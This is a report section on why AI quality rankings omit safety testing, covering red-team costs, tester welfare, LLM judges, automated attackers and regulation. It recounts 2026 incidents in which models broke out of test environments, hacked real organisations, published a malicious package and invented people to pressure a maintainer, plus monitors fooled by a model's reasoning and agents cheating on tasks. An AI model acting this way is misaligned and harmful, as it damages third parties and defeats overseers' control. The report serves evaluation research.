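Compute, the processing power that models run on, costs little for single replies but much more for agents. In the cybersecurity tests that went wrong in 2026, described below, the runs Anthropic investigated lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours each. Testers pay for both the model and the simulated network it attacks throughout a run. The cost of short requests also adds up. In one campaign, human experts sent Anthropic's models about 2.04 million requests, which would cost about $20,000 at one cent each.

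Tests of dangerous knowledge also need secure handling, because the outputs may include usable instructions. Organisers have to vet the testers, restrict access to the transcripts and record who saw what. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes serious gaps at Anthropic, where roughly 50,000 contractors had access to models without the biological filters and held around 133 million exchanges with them. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and many could not have screened out even the lower tier of attacker in Anthropic's classification.

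The setting that turned off the filters also turned off logging, so nobody could find the conversations later without going through raw transcripts. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026, a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of the vendors, for instance as a red-teamer. Better vetting and logging would have cost money and made it slower to recruit so many people.

### The strain on testers and raters

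Reading abusive, sexual or violent text for hours a day can harm people's mental health. The best-known case concerns workers in Kenya who labelled such text for OpenAI. Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* in January 2023 that they took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI paid their employer, the contractor Sama, $12.50 an hour. Four workers told Perrigo the job had left them mentally scarred. They were entitled to counselling but described it as rare and unhelpful. Sama disputed parts of their account. The workers' labels helped train a filter, but safety raters read much the same material.

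Red-teamers also have to write harmful text, often while playing the part of someone who wants to hurt people. In *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025), Pendse, Gergle and colleagues argue that red-teamers' unmet mental health needs are a workplace safety problem. They compare red-teamers with actors, therapists, conflict photographers and content moderators, whose professions have ways of coping with similar demands. The comparison is plausible, but it doesn't measure how many red-teamers are affected or how badly.

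Employers can tell applicants what the work involves, limit the time anyone spends on the worst material, let people skip a topic, and provide counselling during paid hours. Paying per item undermines most of these measures, because a rater who takes a break or skips a disturbing reply earns less.

Automation can reduce the amount of harmful text that people see. *Persona Teaming* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives protecting human testers as one reason to use models as attackers. But filtering replies before people read them can make each hour of the remaining work worse. If 5% of replies are harmful, that is also the share a rater sees in a random sample. If the rater reads only replies that a judge has flagged, and half of those flags are correct, the share rises to 50%. The remaining raters therefore need more protection, even though total exposure falls.

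### When a test does damage

In 2026, tests of models' hacking ability harmed or threatened people outside the test. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability. They then reached the internal systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the models also got into other companies' environments, including a Modal Labs customer's.

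Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. The company disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a computer to find a hidden piece of text. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. It stayed there for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time of the report had noticed anything.

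In a third case, security staff at UK AISI noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm but acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

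These incidents had several causes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that testers had deliberately turned off the models' cyber safeguards to measure their full abilities. The internet connection was a mistake in Anthropic's tests but intentional in AISI's. Anthropic's prompts wrongly stated that the models had no internet access and did not specify which systems they were allowed to attack. Errors in some of AISI's prompts made the task look impossible to complete within its limits. Monitoring was also too weak. OpenAI received an alert on 27 June, but its staff let the evaluation continue. Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models. After finding a fourth incident, it concluded that the models had also acted recklessly and explained away evidence that the targets were real. AISI is introducing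 tighter control of internet access, live monitoring and checks that each task can be solved as intended. OpenAI plans to confine its agents more strictly and centralise its response to incidents. These corrections take time and staff. Reuters reported that Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models for several weeks, and ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reported that the company was moving 150 product engineers mainly to security work.

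### How closely LLM judges agree with people

Whether the $7.50 judge can replace the $2,700 panel depends on the task. In an early study, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with people at choosing the better of two chatbot answers. More recent figures come from the survey of rating practices by Kunilovskaya and colleagues and the comparison of eight automated judges by Wan and colleagues, both discussed earlier.

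| Task | Agreement between program and people | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better of two chatbot answers (2023) | Over 80% | About the same |
| Extracting what a paper reports about its raters (2026) | 79.9% | 79.2% |
| Deciding whether a reply shows a successful attack (2026) | Cohen's kappa of .21 to .81, depending on the judge | Not measured, because one person labelled the replies |

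The first two rows suggest that a good LLM judge can replace one typical rater for these tasks. The third row is less encouraging, although four of the eight judges were simpler programs.

A model can match one human rater without matching a panel. Five people make partly different mistakes, which tend to cancel out, while five calls to one model often repeat the same mistake. Skye and Eam (2026), in *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, had GPT-6 Luna grade every answer three times and averaged the grades. Averaging smooths out random variation, but if the judge is consistently too lenient on polite refusals that still give harmful advice, the average will be too lenient.

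Zheng and colleagues found that LLM judges tend to prefer answers in a certain position, longer answers, and answers they wrote themselves. Testers can deal with the position bias by showing each pair in both orders. Arena's voters also tend to prefer longer answers, so a judge can agree well with people and still share this bias. To keep a judge from favoring its own answers, testers can use one from a different company.

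LLM judges can also be misled by the reasoning of the model they assess, which matters more as they assess long agent runs. After the 2026 incidents, Anthropic tested whether its new monitors, which are LLM judges that look for dangerous behaviour, would have caught them. Monitors that read the model's reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation convinced them too. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence one piece at a time, without the earlier reasoning, the copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. A judge might therefore do better if it assessed what an agent did before reading its explanation.

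Model judges can review far more transcripts than people can. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. A person spending one minute on each flagged transcript would have needed about 153,000 hours, or 77 working years. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. That is reassuring about large failures, but it doesn't show how many cases the first scan missed.

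### From human attackers to automated ones

Perez and colleagues showed in 2022 that one language model could write test questions for another while a classifier picked out the offensive replies. They found tens of thousands, far more than a small team could have found by hand. According to Deng and colleagues, a common later method is to have a model rewrite a starting set of prompts many times to cover more kinds of risk.

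Such programs were fast, but people were still better at defeating strong defences. In the 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues, more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes and beat every defence they faced, including some that held up better against automated attacks. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, reported in March that agents had done much worse than people at devising ways around Anthropic's internal monitoring.

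By October, Anthropic reported that an automated system, since named Anvil, had matched or beaten the best human submission in all 24 combinations of eight biosecurity questions and three classifier versions. It won 23 of them in 24 to 48 hours, while the human bounties took weeks to months. Anthropic had aimed to outperform the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty by January 2027.

The result is strong evidence that machines can now find severe failures faster than people in a bounty program can, at least in this field. But the 24 combinations come from only eight questions, and Anthropic built both the attacker and the safeguards and judged the results. Anvil may also have had better information than the human participants, since 智东西 mentions tools for probing the classifier's scores, which they might not have had.

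智东西 also reports that Claude sorted samples of both sides' attempts into 54 types of attack. People and Anvil both found 30 of them, people alone found 18, and Anvil alone found six. The types that only people found were less harmful, with a median score of 0.38 compared with 0.65 for those that only Anvil found. Even so, a developer that used only Anvil would have missed a third of the types in this comparison.

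Human and automated testing are also less distinct than such a contest suggests. In the campaign with 2.04 million requests, the experts needed about 102,000 requests and more than 27 hours to make their first important finding. That is about one request a second, so they must have used simple software to send them. Anvil, which can plan its own search, needed 435 requests for a similar finding.

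Outside testers who want to automate attacks with the strongest models may need permission from the companies whose models they are testing, because the attacking models have safeguards of their own. When Anthropic left these safeguards on, they blocked 97% of Anvil's sessions, most of them at the first request. Skye and Eam left biological and medical questions out of their experiment to avoid triggering safeguards.

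### Combining people and machines

Most practical designs combine manual and automated testing. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes manual red-teaming as slow and resource-intensive, and recommends automated testing with strategic human oversight. Chouldechova and colleagues think manual work is still critical for finding new kinds of attack. They also quote Anthropic's description of red-teaming as a "precursor" to automated measurement. In that arrangement, programs keep testing for the weaknesses that people have found.

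Reusing earlier findings can save a lot of time. To test for one kind of information leak, Anthropic built a collection of 79 sessions, each pairing a task with an approach that had worked before. According to 智东西, this cut evaluation time from about a day to three hours and still ranked different versions of the safeguard in the same order. Like any fixed set, the collection will become outdated, so it has to be refreshed with new searches.

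For judging, testers can have the LLM judge read every reply and people read a random sample. The estimated rate of harmful replies is then

*J* + (*h* − *j*),

where *J* is the share of all replies that the judge flags, *j* is the share it flags in the sample, and *h* is the share that people flag in the same sample. Suppose the judge flags 8% of 10,000 replies. In a sample of 400, it flags 9% and people flag 6%. The corrected estimate is 8% + (6% − 9%) = 5%.

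This saves more human labeling the more often the judge agrees with the people. If they disagree on 16 of the 400 replies, the corrected estimate is about as precise as one from 550 human labels without a judge, which is a modest saving. If they disagree on only four, it is about as precise as one from 1,900 human labels.

A random sample works less well when harm is rare. If one reply in 200 is harmful, a sample of 400 will contain about two harmful replies, too few to estimate how many the judge misses. People should then read a larger share of the flagged replies, along with some that the judge passed, and weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

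### Decisions that stay with people

A program can apply a rule for what counts as harm or a successful attack, but people still have to choose the rule and answer for it. In one of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, outside experts attempted 22 combinations of task and model and reported success in 11, but Anthropic accepted only two. 智东西 reports that in the other nine, the experts had used a second model with weaker safeguards or none to write or run some of the code, while Anthropic's rule required the protected model to do everything itself. That rule makes sense for measuring one model's safeguards. But a real attacker can use several models, so a company worried about the overall danger might well count all 11.

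Someone also has to check the automated work, preferably someone with a reason to look for mistakes. Anthropic's first review of its cybersecurity tests relied on an automated search that missed a set of transcripts, and the company reported three incidents. It found the missing transcripts, which contained a fourth, only when it was collecting material for an independent investigation by METR.

Models are a poor substitute for the people a harm affects. Deng and colleagues tried to add different viewpoints to automated red-teaming by having GPT-4o rewrite prompts in the role of an invented person. Without a role, 11% of the attacks succeeded. With two expert roles, a political strategist and a historical revisionist, the rates were 18% and 28%, but the prompts became more alike. With either of two ordinary users, a stay-at-home mother and a yoga instructor, the rate was 13%.

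GPT-4o also answered the prompts and judged the answers, so a kind of harm it fails to recognise could go unnoticed at every stage. A more varied set of attacks is useful, but the experiment can't show what a real yoga instructor would try, or which replies she would find harmful. In Google DeepMind's *STAR* exercise, members of targeted groups judged text to be hate speech more often than outsiders did. The researchers could find this only because they had recruited members of those groups and asked them.

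## Why would a suite built around output quality leave them out?

Programs can now do much of the attacking and judging, so cost doesn't fully explain why the best-known model rankings include so little of this testing. Some of the other reasons people give are sound, but others are objections that quality suites have already overcome in their own tests.

### What suites and developers report

The fullest count of what developers use dates from 2024. Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, in *SafetyPrompts*, collected 144 open datasets for testing or improving the safety of language models. They then took the 50 highest entries on Chatbot Arena in July 2024, which came from 29 model releases, and checked which of these datasets the developers had reported results on. Only 14 of the 144 appeared, six of them just once. (Kaiyom and colleagues took their lower figures, 102 and 12, from an earlier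 version of this survey.)

Thirteen of the 29 releases came with no safety results, including GPT-4o, the strongest model on the list. OpenAI published a safety report on GPT-4o in August 2024, three months after releasing the model. A model released without safety results may therefore already have been tested, but customers couldn't see the results when it came out. Of the 16 releases that reported safety results, 11 used test data that the developer didn't disclose.

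Some general-purpose suites of that period did include safety tests. HELM scored toxicity, and the Evaluation Harness, a widely used collection of tests from the research group EleutherAI, covered sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and knowledge relevant to chemical weapons.

Today's leaderboards mostly report safety separately. Artificial Analysis does so in its Safety Index, and Arena published its first safety ranking of agents on 3 December 2026. The dashboard described in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* also has a separate risk index.

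None of the nine tests in the Intelligence Index includes harmful requests, adversarial attacks or toxicity scoring, so a model loses no points for helping a criminal. Programs do all the grading. The parts of the index closest to safety are a penalty for breaking guardrails in business software and the 5% of the score given for not making up answers. Artificial Analysis also notes that a model may lose points for being too cautious if every service offering it blocks a test question, though the effect is too small to matter.

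Developers' reports now cover more than they did in 2024. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 gives attack success rates, for example. According to the Center for AI Safety, Google acknowledges risky behaviour in areas such as cybersecurity in its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro. But developers differ greatly in how much they disclose. In July, the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, graded nine companies on information sharing. One received a B+, two received a B−, and the other six received a D+ or lower.

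### Objections that quality suites have already overcome

Many quality tests have no reference answer, yet people commonly cite the lack of one as a reason to leave out safety tests. The business documents in AA-Briefcase could be good in many different ways, and LLM judges still score them. A refusal test is often easier to mark, because nobody disputes that a model should refuse a request for a nerve agent recipe. So people raise this objection to fixed safety tests mostly out of habit. It does apply to red-teaming, where nobody knows the questions in advance.

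Another objection is that results don't repeat. Quality scores vary too, so Artificial Analysis runs several of its tests three or five times. Arena likewise gave each dangerous request to each model five times. But two red teams may find quite different failures in the same model, which is a good reason not to turn their findings into a score. A suite could still print the most serious findings next to its quality scores.

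Contested definitions are a better reason, and they kept bias and ideological preference out of the first Safety Index. Yet Artificial Analysis uses a panel of three language models to score how professional a document looks, which is also a matter of judgement. The caution is understandable, because a disputed verdict on a model's politics would cause far more trouble than one on slide layout. But it has more to do with controversy than with measurement, and it doesn't justify leaving out harms that almost everyone condemns.

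### Cost, delay and separate teams

A software team may rerun its evaluation suite after every change, perhaps several times a day. The team can't run a seven-week bounty or hire virologists each time, so delay is a good reason to leave expert red-teaming and studies with human participants out of the routine suite.

Delay is a poor reason to leave out automated safety tests. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that for several safety benchmarks, about ten well-chosen prompts were enough to estimate a model's score, which cut the cost by 97% to 99%. The method is adaptive, like some computerised school exams. A program picks each prompt based on the model's earlier responses. If the model handles a moderately difficult prompt safely, the program picks a harder one, because an easy one would reveal little.

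Ten prompts can show roughly where a model stands on a known scale but are unlikely to reveal a new kind of failure. A sensible schedule would use a short test for every change, the full benchmarks before each release, and experts when the model or its use changes substantially.

Large developers also have separate teams for safety testing, which often happens later. This is reasonable because the testers may need secure rooms and a version of the model without safeguards. The Future of Life Institute (2025) records that the longest continuous access any outside evaluator had to GPT-5 before its release was between two and three weeks. OpenAI gave outside evaluators both early versions and final candidates. Testing early versions leaves more time to fix problems, but only tests of the final candidates show what customers will get.

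Even if a separate team runs the safety tests, the people who publish the quality scores could include the latest safety results, with the date and model version. If they don't, a customer may wrongly assume that the suite covered everything that mattered.

### Dangerous material and bad news

Some safety prompts and replies would help an attacker, which is a sound reason not to publish them, but the scores can still be published. Gray Swan publishes break rates for biological weapons while keeping the prompts private. Quality suites also use private data, including the 657 tasks in AutomationBench-AA. A small university group without secure storage has a stronger case for not running hazardous safety tests itself, but it can cite results from someone who has.

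The least respectable reason is that developers gain little by publishing bad news. A developer that reports a 6% failure rate looks worse than a rival that reports nothing, even if the rival's true rate is 30%. Reporting a weakness can also have serious consequences, as Anthropic learned when the US government responded to a single jailbreak with export controls.

This explains why developers keep quiet, but it doesn't excuse them, and it applies much less to an independent suite that tests everyone's models. Public ratings may offset the problem a little. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*, information sharing is one of six categories in the Future of Life Institute's overall grade. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral each received an F. It is unclear whether customers consider these grades.

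### What a quality ranking hides

Artificial Analysis plots its Safety Index against its Intelligence Index in one chart. If every model lay close to a single rising line, a quality ranking would also serve as a safety ranking, and a separate safety test would add little. The further the models are from that line, the more a buyer misses by looking only at quality. A second chart plots the refusal rate alone against intelligence, so it doesn't account for over-refusal.

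Results from July 2026 show that models with similar quality scores can differ greatly in how much it costs to get past their safeguards. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 60, GPT-5.6 Sol 59 and Grok 4.5 54. Grok cost $0.31 per task and Fable $2.75, so a buyer who knew only these results might well choose Grok. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* estimates that an attacker would need $58 to find a reliable way past Grok's safeguards, and more than $14,000 for either of the other two models.

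In this example, the two models with the highest quality scores are also the best protected, so the quality ranking would not have misled the buyer. The size of the quality gap would have, because quality differs by a tenth while the estimated cost of an attack differs by a factor of more than 240. In other cases the ranking can mislead too. The Center for AI Safety reported that Gemini 3 Pro, Google's leading model in late 2025, came only ninth on its risk index.

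Arena's agent safety ranking shows differences between models that quality tests would miss. Arena went through 180,000 real conversations and picked out 735 requests that a model should refuse, involving cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy. It gave these requests to 15 open-weight models working as agents in an isolated environment, and other models judged whether each agent had helped.

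On average, the agents complied in about 15% of runs. The rate ranged from 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small, from the US company Thinking Machines, to 44.2% for M3.1 Flash, from the Chinese company MiniMax. When Arena counted a request as successful if the agent complied in any of the five runs, the average rose to 28.8% and M3.1 Flash's rate to 68.3%.

Agents that began by using a tool complied in 26.9% of cases, compared with 2.1% for those that began by writing a reply. In 29.5% of cases, the agent refused only after taking some action, which a judge who read only the final message would have missed. Arena calls the ranking a preview and has not yet tested closed models this way, so the ranking can't show whether those models behave better.

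Some hidden problems involve no attacker or forbidden request. Gray Swan's tests of Gemini 4 Hydrogen found cheating on ordinary tasks in 18.6% of runs. Gray Swan also reports rates of 17.0% for sycophancy and 30.7% for dark patterns, which manipulate users into choices they might not otherwise make. A quality suite might even reward some of this behaviour. An agent that passes a coding test by cheating gets the point unless somebody checks its method, and a rater may prefer a flattering answer.

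Leaving out human evaluation hides a different problem, which is that a model may be able to produce the right answer but fail to convey it to the person using it. The medical trial by Bean and others showed this.

### Averages and thresholds

Adding a safety test to a quality suite may change very little. Suppose model A scores 0.90 on each of nine quality tests and 0.60 on one safety test, while model B scores 0.85 on each quality test and 0.95 on safety. If the suite weights all ten tests equally, A still ranks first, with an average of 0.87 to B's 0.86.

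| | Nine quality tests | Safety test | Plain average | Safety of at least 0.80? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.90 each | 0.60 | 0.87 | No |
| Model B | 0.85 each | 0.95 | 0.86 | Yes |

A's average is (9 × 0.90 + 0.60) / 10 = 0.87, and B's is (9 × 0.85 + 0.95) / 10 = 0.86, so the less safe model ranks first. If the buyer instead requires a safety score of at least 0.80, A is excluded and B ranks first.

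An average lets gains on some tests offset losses on others. With ten equally weighted tests, a gain of 0.01 on each of the nine quality tests offsets a loss of 0.09 on safety. When the safety score measures whether a model helps people build weapons, better summaries don't make up for a worse score, though they may make up for slightly worse translation.

Giving safety more weight helps only if the weight is large enough. If safety has weight *w* and the quality tests share the rest, A scores 0.90 − 0.30*w* and B scores 0.85 + 0.10*w*, so B leads only when *w* exceeds 0.125. That threshold would change with other scores, and no fixed weight would always produce an acceptable choice. A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and penalises low ones more heavily, still puts A first, by 0.864 to 0.860.

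A threshold prevents this kind of trade because a model must meet it regardless of its other scores. Buyers can then compare the passing models on quality and price. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards takes this approach by defining attacks that any leading model should withstand.

Some quality tests already apply the same idea to single tasks. In FrontierCode 2.0, which makes up 15% of the Intelligence Index, a code change that fails any blocking check scores zero, however good the rest of it is. But the index then averages those zeros with all the other scores.

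Setting a threshold at 0.80 rather than 0.75 is a judgement about acceptable harm, and somebody has to defend it. Chance also affects whether a model near the threshold passes. If a model's true safety score is exactly 0.80 and the test has 100 prompts, the standard error is 0.04, and the model will fall short in nearly half of all tests. With 400 prompts, a buyer could require an observed score of about 0.83, which a model with a true score of 0.80 would reach only about one time in twenty. However, some models slightly better than 0.80 would also fail.

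A model can also easily pass a threshold despite a weakness in one area if the safety score is an average. According to Auton AI News' *EU AI Enforcement Tightens as Enterprise Gaps Widen* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% on direct prompt injection, where the user writes the attack, and 97.13% on indirect injection. The average is 98.56%, but if the missing points are successful attacks, the failure rates are 0.01% and 2.87%, a 287-fold difference. A company whose agent reads strangers' emails should set its threshold for the indirect injection score alone.

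Missing results also make models harder to compare. Gray Swan lists 16 evaluation results for GPT-6.2 Astra but only eight for Gemini 4 Neon. Averaging the available results would compare the models on different tests, and could reward a developer for avoiding tests its model would fail. Evaluators applying a threshold should therefore test the model when a result is missing, rather than count the missing result as a pass.

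### When leaving them out is reasonable

A narrow research comparison often doesn't need safety tests. A bioweapons test wouldn't help two researchers find out which of two training methods produces better Finnish translations. Safety tests become relevant if the researchers also release the models, because fine-tuning on harmless examples can weaken safeguards, as Fraser and colleagues found.

A low-risk use can also justify less testing. A publisher might use a model to suggest titles for articles that an editor will read. The worst likely outcome is an embarrassing suggestion that the editor deletes. A program that sorts incoming invoices can be riskier than it looks, because the invoices come from strangers, who could hide instructions in them. If the program can also make payments, it needs adversarial testing.

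The most common good reason is that someone tests safety at another stage. The suite's report should then say so and identify the test, the exact model version and the date. One line is enough, such as "This score covers output quality only; the safety team tested the same version in November." Otherwise, readers can't tell whether the omission was deliberate.

### What the law requires

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them with standardised, up-to-date methods, and to conduct and document adversarial testing to find and reduce systemic risks. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

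The duty has applied since August 2025, but providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market into compliance. In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to impose fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By October, Auton AI News was reporting on enforcement letters under the Act.

A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 describes one way to comply. Its safety chapter lists four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The listed methods include red-teaming and studies of human uplift as well as ordinary benchmarks, and signatories are generally expected to involve independent outside evaluators. Providers that don't sign must show by other means that they comply.

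These rules cover only part of the testing a customer might want. The code's four named risks don't include rude language or over-refusal. Article 55 also applies to the companies that provide the models, so companies that only rank them can lawfully leave safety out of their leaderboards.

The United States has no comparable federal duty. President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on 2 June 2026. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) describes its framework as voluntary in form, but the order provides for classified benchmarks run by the National Security Agency and a period in which the government can review models before release. According to the lobbying firm BGR Group (2026), this voluntary review lasts 30 days and the order imposes no new mandatory regulations. The order may also build on the work of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST.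 Major developers already have voluntary agreements with CAISI for pre-release tests of cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

Reviews are voluntary, but developers may hesitate to decline one because Trump's administration used export controls against Fable 5 ten days after he signed the order.

State law adds some firmer duties. Another law firm, Pillsbury, notes that New York and California have passed laws on the most advanced models. California's law, as passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release such a model. Pillsbury also describes a bipartisan draft bill in Congress that would temporarily override certain state AI laws, so these duties may not last.

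Some people want the federal government to go further. King & Spalding quotes Senator Josh Hawley, who supports the order's aims but wants reporting and monitoring to be mandatory. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026), published in December, calls for compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release. Customers would not necessarily learn more from mandatory tests, though. If the government relies on classified benchmarks, buyers might not see whether a model passed.
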